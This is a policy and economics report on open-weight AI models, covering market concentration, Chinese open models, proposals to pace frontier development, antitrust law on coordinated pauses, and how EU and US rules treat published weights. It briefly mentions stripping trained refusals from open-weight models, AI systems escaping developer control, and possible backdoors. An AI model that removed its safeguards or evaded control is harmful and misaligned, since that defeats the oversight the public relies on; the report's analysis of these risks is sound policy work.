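Nagle and Yue's less-discussed estimate is that customers would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more each year if open models disappeared. This is the benefit people already get from open models, and it is small compared with the possible savings. The estimate would be too low if closed developers raised their prices once the cheap alternative had gone.

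### The congressional report and its three companies

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China conclude that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They find that companies choose these models mainly for their low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight alternative competes on both price and performance.

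Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, gave the committees documents and briefings. All three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to Uren. Airbnb said closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". DoorDash said it treats model output as untrusted and uses hashes to check that it has the right files. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

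Three companies' examples can show why a business might choose Chinese models, but they are too few to show how many businesses do. Even a company that uses them may not use them much. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Airbnb told CNBC its AI runs mainly on American models and its use of Chinese ones is "limited".

In their July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen of the two committees accept that companies use Chinese models partly as "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". Their agreement with this part of the open camp's case carries some weight because they want less reliance on Chinese models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reports that nearly 200 American startups similarly argued that broad restrictions would raise their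 costs and strengthen the large closed vendors. The startups have an interest in cheap models, but they are also the customers an oligopoly would overcharge.

Building on Kimi K2.5 made Cursor less dependent on the companies that sell closed models. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August in a deal that valued it at $60 billion. Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint. It can consider this partly because its new owner trains models, whereas Airbnb would have to find another supplier.

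### How rival hosts lower the price

A closed developer decides who may sell its model and can set a price well above the cost of running it. The developer of an open-weight model under a permissive licence can't do this, because any company with enough chips can sell the same model.

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour to run and produces 40 million tokens an hour when fully occupied. The computing cost is then $0.50 per million tokens. If the only host charges $2.00, a second host can offer the same model at $1.80 and take most of its customers. The first host can respond with $1.60, and both can keep cutting until the price just covers computing, staff and a modest profit. Neither host has to recover the cost of training the model, because neither paid for it.

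The price doesn't fall all the way, partly because hosts differ in speed, reliability and security, and customers will pay something for each. A half-empty server costs $1.00 per million tokens in this example, so a large host with steady demand can undercut a small one, and hosting could become concentrated too.

Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which can use it to take a share of each sale or to refuse a host altogether. Large hosts therefore compete on Moonshot's terms, and their competition doesn't have to push the price down to the cost of computing.

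Competition among hosts also limits what closed developers can charge, though less directly. Customers will pay extra for a better model, but only up to the value of the improvement. If an adequate open model costs $0.60, a closed developer charging $6.00 has to offer an improvement worth at least $5.40 to the customer.

On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level. Mozilla calls this the first increase in the list price of an open model. If the old price covered the cost of computing, rival hosts could keep offering the weights DeepSeek had already published at that price, and DeepSeek would lose customers. If they couldn't afford to, the old price was probably subsidised.

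The congressional report says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and cheap computing power, and that they have now begun to charge the users they made dependent on them. The chairmen compare this to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove.

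The comparison only partly fits open weights, because customers keep the model they have and other hosts can go on selling it. The risk is mostly that the next model will cost more or won't be open. Replacing a model can take months of work, according to the committees, so customers may accept a higher price for a while.

### Who gets credit for an open model

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so a company with 30% of the market adds nine times as much as one with 10%.

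The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) call a market highly concentrated in their 2023 merger guidelines when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version. The FTC's chairman kept the 2023 guidelines in force in February 2025. A high score isn't illegal, but it makes the agencies more suspicious of mergers.

Take an invented market in which three closed developers have 30%, 25% and 12% of use, and open-weight models have the other 33%. The closed developers contribute:

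30² + 25² + 12² = 900 + 625 + 144 = 1,669

The total depends on who gets credit for the open models:

| Who gets the 33% | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal hosts | 1,669 + 10 × 3.3² | 1,778 |
| Four equal model makers | 1,669 + 4 × 8.25² | 1,941 |
| One model maker | 1,669 + 33² | 2,758 |

Market concentration is just below the threshold if sales are attributed to the hosts and above it if they are attributed to the four makers. Both measures are valid, for different purposes. Hosts are the right sellers to count when asking whether today's customers can find a fair price. It makes more sense to count the makers when asking whether there will be another good open model next year, because the hosts can't produce one.

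Small differences in ownership can also change how concentrated the market is judged to be. If the closed developer with 12% owned one of the ten hosts, the two would count as one firm with a 15.3% share, and the index would rise from 1,778 to 1,857. This overlap is realistic because large cloud companies sell both their own models and other developers' models.

The row with one maker could roughly apply even to a market with several developers. Most of the widely used open models come from Chinese developers, and the committees note that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. These developers compete fiercely now, but if the government could stop all of them from publishing, customers would be closer to having one supplier than four.

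If the open models disappeared and their users moved to the three closed developers in proportion to those developers' existing shares, the shares would become about 45%, 37% and 18%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 3,718. Open models therefore cut concentration by roughly half, whether their usage is counted under the companies that host them or the four developers that made them.

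But this result is for shares of use, not revenue. If open models had only 4% of the revenue and the closed developers divided the other 96% in the same proportions as before, the index would be about 3,430, and it would hardly change with how the open share was attributed. Advocates can therefore cite tokens to show that open weights disperse the market, and critics can cite revenue to dispute it. Use is the more relevant measure for a customer worried about being cut off, because it shows how many people already have an alternative. Revenue is a better guide to which companies can afford to train the next generation of models.

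### Who will keep publishing

Competition among hosts makes open models cheap, but it also makes their training hard to fund. If hosts push the price down to the cost of running the models, nothing is left over for training, so developers need another source of money.

In practice, open-weight models come from companies that profit from other products, such as Nvidia and Meta, or from Chinese developers with outside support. Either group could stop releasing them. Meta has already changed course twice. Its earlier Llama family defined the field in 2023 and 2024, according to Fortune, and now handles less than 1% of the traffic on OpenRouter. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Llama as the most downloaded family, with more than a billion downloads, and by March developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of it, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found.

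Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have released American open-weight models, but Uren thinks they are not as good as the Chinese ones. According to KrASIA, Zuckerberg blames this partly on the law, because American laboratories face more restrictions on their training data. The congressional report proposes a national open-weight programme, which would give developers another source of money but also make them depend on the government.

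Both sides can cite the speed with which Qwen and DeepSeek replaced Llama. To critics, it shows that customers can't count on any particular developer. Advocates can answer that when Meta faltered, others took its place within about a year, as one would hope in a competitive market. That answer holds as long as enough companies can afford to train near the frontier, and training keeps getting more expensive.

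Larger companies are buying the services through which people find and use open models. According to Mozilla, the payments company Stripe agreed on 19 August to buy OpenRouter. In September, TNW reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open.

The Nvidia purchase doesn't change the concentration index, because Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models, so neither company's share of its own market changes. The purchase could still do harm by connecting the two businesses. Nvidia could give its own models the best places on the site, or make versions of models that run well on its chips easier to download than versions suited to a rival's. It would also see which models are becoming popular before most of its competitors do.

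Nvidia has reasons to keep its promise. It sells more chips when more people run models, whoever made them, so a site that drove developers away would hurt its main business. Developers can also publish the same files elsewhere, and people who have already downloaded a model would still have it. But moving two million models and getting their users to switch sites would take time, and until then Nvidia would own the main site people use to avoid depending on large suppliers.

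## Economic and legal analysis of agreements among leading developers

A concentrated market is more worrying if its largest sellers can agree on what to sell and when. By early December 2026, the leading American developers had jointly promised to check their own models but had not publicly agreed to slow down. Several had asked the government to help with stricter limits.

### What developers have promised and requested

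"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July letter, asked the government only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. But some of its signers were senior enough to carry one out. Fortune lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them.

Amodei's September essay went further by proposing that companies agree on how fast they may develop AI. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes terms they might agree to. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model passed specified safety tests before further development or release. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

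Rivals responded quickly but vaguely. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

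The White House accord of 29 September sets controls on AI models but does not limit how fast companies develop them. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to keep them from breaking into other systems. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they also agreed to meet to set common standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord has no legal force until that happens. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while testing for different things.

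| Measure | Who has committed to it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | The six signatories of the accord | Voluntary |
| Common safety standards | The same six companies | They have promised to meet regularly |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Work has begun at Anthropic |
| Limits on the pace of development | No group of companies | Anthropic has set some for itself |
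| Terms with China | The two governments | An incident hotline and further talks |

Anthropic adopted its own limits in the autumn. If a model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it in research on later models, except for safety work. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

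In July, Axios described a consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic has shown that a company can do so briefly, but this may put it at a serious disadvantage. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose almost half its lead.

The promise on evaluators is also weaker than it first seemed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls it an excellent commitment but finds that neither company is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

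### Who did not sign the accord

The six signatories include neither the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba nor Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab, two American developers of open-weight models.

The accord includes companies that release open-weight models. Meta and Nvidia signed it and publish weights, and Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models alongside their closed ones. But the companies most likely to publish a frontier model during a slowdown have made no commitments. A signatory's promise to monitor deployment also covers less of an open-weight model's use than of a closed one's.

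### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

A safety test costs roughly the same for large and small companies. A $5 million test would take 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 50% from one that earns $10 million. A rule requiring the test may even benefit the large company. If the rule drives out a rival whose customers would bring the large company $20 million in profit, the large company gains $15 million after paying for the test.

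Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the economic concept of raising rivals' costs to embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted voluntarily and wants governments to require of its competitors. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic. It would be 40% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year. A smaller company would need fewer evaluators, but it would still have to build secure access for them and find staff to answer their questions.

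Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in The New Indian Express, answers with the economist George Stigler's argument from half a century earlier that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Supporters of pacing often answer that they are sincere. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. There is no reason to doubt him, but a sincere proposal can still protect incumbents. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans closed the legal shops. According to *Il Foglio*, Amodei plays both roles.

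The law can exempt small companies from testing requirements. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter burdens on companies that are not at the frontier, and Anthropic's proposed legislation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts its testing duties on frontier developers. A startup earning $10 million would then not have to pay for a $5 million test. Revenue is also a poor measure of the burden on a company that does reach the frontier. If training a model costs $500 million, a $5 million test adds 1% to the cost for newcomers and incumbents alike.

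Exempting smaller companies doesn't remove every advantage the leading ones have. A company that grows past the threshold takes on all the duties at once, which may discourage it from growing. What a test requires can also matter more than what it costs. If the leading companies wrote a standard that required developers to monitor their users after release, every closed service could comply but no open-weight developer could, even if compliance were free. The accord's signatories have promised to meet and establish standards, so rivals have good reason to ask who else will take part.

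According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a framework that would require frontier developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a rating and assignment system to stop them from choosing the most lenient one. Accenture, as a paid contractor and business partner, would presumably not meet the financial independence requirement, although METR might.

### How a slowdown resembles a cartel

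A traditional cartel makes money by producing less. If oil companies all pump fewer barrels, the price rises, and each can earn more from the oil it still sells. An agreement to slow AI development would restrict a different kind of output, since customers could still use existing models as much as they wanted but would wait longer for better ones. The companies would save money because much of their spending on new models only keeps them from losing customers to each other.

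Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion from their current models, and training the next one costs $4 billion. A company that trains alone takes $6 billion in sales from its rival. If both train, neither gains customers and both pay for the training. The table shows one company's profit in billions of dollars:

| | Rival waits | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 4 |
| Company trains | 12 | 6 |

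Each company earns more by training, whatever its rival does, so both train and earn $6 billion each. If they could trust each other to wait, each would earn $10 billion.

Safety advocates cite this prisoner's dilemma to explain why companies need to slow down together, but it is also why companies form cartels. The table leaves out everyone except the two companies, so it can't show whether their agreement is a safety measure or a cartel. If both companies wait, customers lose the benefit of a better model, but other people may avoid a cyberattack or an epidemic. The agreement is good for the public only if the harm avoided is greater than the benefit lost, and the companies profit in either case.

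Investments in rivals strengthen the suspicion. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it. A company that owns part of a rival gains less from taking that rival's customers, so it already has less reason to compete.

An agreement to slow down at the frontier would be an unusual cartel, however, because it would help the competitors that did not join. If the leaders slow down and the followers don't, the followers catch up within months. A company that cared only about profit would want an agreement that also held back the followers. The proposed limits therefore look less like a plan to protect incumbents, provided they apply only to the leaders.

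Advocates of limits can also reply that the market may become even more concentrated without them. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model may improve it faster than anyone else can, and its lead will grow until it has no real competitors. Limiting how quickly a model can help to build its successor would then restrain the leader most. This is a reason to doubt that the market would stay competitive without limits, but it doesn't show that the leaders should write the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has much to say about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

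### What US antitrust law forbids

The lawyer Nicholas Felstead examined the legality of a coordinated slowdown before Amodei proposed one. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Lawfare, June 2026), he starts from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit production are usually illegal per se.

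Felstead thinks a court could well put a coordinated pause there too, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products. The risk depends on how they arrange it. He goes through versions of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which a dangerous test result at one company causes others to stop similar work:

| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because the companies have made no agreement |
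| Each company contracts separately with a shared auditor that can trigger a pause | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies agree with each other to pause | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |
| The law requires companies to pause | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

For a pause to be effective, companies would need clear commitments, a way to notify each other, inspections and penalties for cheating. These features would also make the pause easier to prosecute, because a plaintiff could use each of them as evidence that an agreement existed.

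A safety purpose would probably not make such an agreement lawful. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive price bidding among members by arguing that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Holland & Knight also cite a 1990 case in which lawyers for poor defendants refused new work until the government raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se.

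The law leaves some room for the opposite result. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes on output limits, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because college sports can't exist without some agreement among competitors. It still struck down the limits on televised football. AI companies might argue that their industry also needs some joint rules to avoid disaster, though it can produce models without them. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from these companies.

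Company lawyers would not want to rely on that sympathy, because a losing defendant pays three times the damages and customers could bring class actions after the first judgment. Even a company that expected to win might spend years in court, so legal uncertainty alone can prevent an agreement that judges would have allowed.

### Lawful routes and the request for a waiver

Companies can cooperate on safety in many ways without agreeing on release dates. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. Holland & Knight advises companies to invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects some joint research, but it is meant for companies that do research together, whereas a pause is an agreement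 to forgo some research.

Even this kind of cooperation lacks clear official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for advice on new ones in February 2026. They had issued no replacement by July, according to aicentral. A submission from the International Center for Law & Economics proposed protecting research partnerships whose members have no more than 25% of the market. That might help several small developers, but a partnership between OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be too large to qualify.

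Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The guidelines would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not bind state attorneys general, who can sue on their own.

Amodei suggests a stronger measure, "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", in a footnote to his September essay that Holland & Knight quote. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) describes this as a request to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of it within hours. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

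The waiver would protect companies from every possible plaintiff only if Congress wrote it into law as an exemption, known as an antitrust safe harbor. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their joint purchases, but the Supreme Court said informal approval gave them no immunity. Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore gives its signatories no exemption. At their planned meetings on standards, they can probably discuss how to audit a model without antitrust risk, but not when to release one.

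A narrow safe harbor could allow companies to agree on safety limits while forbidding any discussion of prices, customers or wages. It could expire after a few years, require the companies to publish each agreement, and let the government or an injured rival challenge it. These conditions would make ordinary collusion harder to hide, but they wouldn't fully answer the smaller companies' objection, because a published agreement can still favor the companies that wrote it.

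Felstead considers a statutory duty to stop at defined levels of danger the cleanest solution, but unlikely in the near term. It would need no waiver, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement. Amodei's November proposals rely on this route. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, extendable by a qualified agency, before a new frontier model can help develop its successor. The prospects for such a law may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*.

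A statute solves the antitrust problem but does not prevent regulatory capture. Companies can legally lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their competitors, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1961 when it ruled in favour of railroads that had campaigned jointly for laws against truckers. Antitrust law therefore offers little protection if the leading AI developers persuade Congress to adopt rules that suit them, so rivals, customers and voters have to object while Congress is still writing the law.

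### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is also investigating the companies that might want its permission to cooperate. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. The inquiry concerns harm to consumers, including harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control, and is not an antitrust case. A separate FTC study in 2024 examined whether partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could affect competition.

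The FTC began its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and plans to demand documents and testimony from executives. At the start of October, it had announced no findings. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the investigation also covers METR, whose staff work as embedded evaluators at Anthropic. Companies may become more careful about what they show evaluators if the evaluators' notes can end up in a federal case.

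The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, criticised the withdrawal of the old guidelines for leaving millions of businesses "in the dark". He has also warned large companies against promoting rules that only they can meet, according to MK.ru's *Власти США пошли в наступление* (2026). He may therefore be willing to clarify the law on safety cooperation without supporting an antitrust exemption for the leading developers.

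### When an outsider publishes comparable weights

Suppose the two companies in the earlier example have agreed to wait, with Congress's permission, and are earning $10 billion each. An outside developer then publishes an equally good model. Customers can get that model from any hosting company for little more than the cost of computing, and each company's profit falls to $2 billion. If both resumed training and produced a better model, each might again have sales of $10 billion and keep $6 billion after paying for the training.

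Before the release, both companies did better with the agreement than without it, although each was tempted to cheat. The release reversed this, and both now do better without the agreement. Inspections and penalties can stop companies from cheating on an agreement they want to keep, but they can't make this one attractive again. Companies that care about safety as well as profit might keep to it for longer, though their investors would presumably question that decision.

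Cartels have always had trouble with outsiders, and published weights make it worse. An oil cartel may be able to tolerate a new producer because the newcomer can sell only what its wells produce, whereas any cloud company with spare chips can sell a published model.

The agreement also loses some of its safety value, because slowing down does little to prevent attacks that people can carry out with the published model. It can still delay abilities that no published model has.

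A law could bind American companies that never signed an agreement. Amodei prefers regulation for this reason, and wrote that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But Congress can't control what Moonshot publishes in Beijing. Export controls on chips and action against distillation might slow Chinese developers, but wouldn't bind them. The United States could also forbid American companies to host or use Chinese models, but, as Amodei wrote in July, such a ban would shield American developers from competition without stopping bad actors.

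An agreement would bind Chinese developers only if the Chinese government had its own reasons to accept it. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a two-sided race, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. This suggests that sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls, although a simple model can't settle a question of foreign policy. The think tank IFP recommends using the official US–China dialogue to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Beijing may be hard to persuade. Alberto reports that the state-run Global Times has already called Amodei's proposal an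 attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

Verification would be difficult because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1963, when they banned the tests they could detect from a distance but not underground tests. Similarly, the two governments could check a promise not to publish models above a certain level of danger far more easily than a promise to develop them slowly, because nobody can release a model to the world in secret. Under such a promise, both countries could still build those models and keep them closed.

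## How laws and proposals treat open weights

The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not forbid developers from publishing weights. They require documents, tests or incident reports, and how much they require depends mainly on the computing power used in training. The US government's testing framework is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models.

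| Rule | Scope and threshold | Duties of a developer who publishes weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | General-purpose models under a free and open-source licence | Copyright policy; public summary of training content | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 training operations, whatever the licence | Also documentation, notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force |
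| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report with each new model; incident reports; for large developers, a public safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Public safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House testing framework | Threshold classified; reportedly closed models only | None | Voluntary |

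### Counting operations

Legislators wanted a threshold that a developer could check before anyone knew what a model could do, so they chose the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold but less than half the American one. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula.

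The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. A model trained on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, can be more capable than that number suggests, so its developer may stay under the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU exempts open-source developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, developers must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. They still have to publish a summary of the training content, which gives outside testers some information about the data but doesn't show whether it included a particular test question.

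Many open-weight licences probably fail this test. The Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to licences with conditions based on the number of users or the type of commercial use. The revenue gate in Kimi K3's licence looks like such a condition. So does the clause in Llama's licence that requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

An open licence makes no difference once a model counts as a systemic risk. The developer still has to test the model, including by attacking it, and report serious incidents. Some of the duties are poorly suited to open weights. A developer without usage logs hears of an incident only if someone else reports it, and security against theft is pointless for a file that anyone can download. The Commission can also ask a developer to recall a model, which an open-weight developer could not do.

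The guidelines also barely cover anyone who removes a model's safeguards. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as many operations as the original training. For the Llama model, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens in their attacks on filtered models. Training the Llama model on that many more tokens would take about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

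### California and New York

SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, because its definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to copy or modify. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

The developer writes the framework, so the law mostly enforces promises the developer chose to make. For example, California could fine Meta under this law for publishing a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon only if Meta had promised not to publish such a model.

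SB 53 also addresses marginal risk. A developer may disregard dangerous information only if people can already find it in a similar form in a textbook or another source that isn't a general-purpose AI model. Developers therefore can't justify a release by pointing to a rival's earlier open-weight model that provides the same information.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that went further. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped some open releases. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's.

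Congress could suspend some state rules before they have much effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The White House framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for publishing or distributing models.

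The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not mention open weights. The framework that officials wrote under it reportedly excludes open-weight models, but was still confidential when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. People briefed on the framework told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also reports that open-weight models are exempt, but adds that officials told companies they were considering including them.

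A week later, WIRED reported that the White House planned to add open models once they reached the level of Mythos or GPT-5.6, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Officials expected the change within months but had published no revised text or threshold. Until they make the change, the government can examine closed models but has no equivalent process for open-weight models, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

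Adding open models would help only with developers willing to take part. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Including open models would matter more for companies such as Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights and want good relations with Washington.

Outsiders can't repeat a classified test, and CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the review framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. If the government extends the framework to open models, the companies that already know its terms will have a head start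 in complying.

### Compulsory tests before release

Anthropic's proposed mandatory test would apply to both open and closed models, but it would be harder for an open-weight model to pass than for an equally capable closed one. A realistic test would examine each model in the form an attacker could obtain, so it would test a closed model with its filters in place and an open-weight model with its trained refusals removed.

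The difference in treatment reflects a difference in risk, but it also has commercial effects. The Hindustan Times editorial on open weights objects that chip controls, mandatory testing and action against distillation together favour "whoever already owns the compute". If a model fails the open-weight test, a company with its own data centres can still sell it as a hosted service, while a university or small laboratory may have no way to offer it to anyone.

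In the United States, a mandatory test might also conflict with the First Amendment, because a developer would need the government's permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts have treated source code as speech partly because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

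If weights are speech, a law requiring approval before release would need strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Under similar rules, a testing agency would have to meet a short deadline and defend any refusal before a judge. Defending a refusal would be difficult if the test were classified, but Congress could write a law that met these conditions.

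A bigger obstacle than the First Amendment is one that Amodei himself acknowledges: an American test would delay Meta's models but not Moonshot's.

### An antitrust exemption in exchange for open releases

The leading developers want legal permission to cooperate on safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that any developer claiming an antitrust safe harbor for this cooperation be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

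The institute argues that customers can't plan around American open models because companies release them irregularly. Chinese models had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Among models above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases had one of two highly permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. The institute regards dependence on Chinese models as a security risk, though it acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in them.

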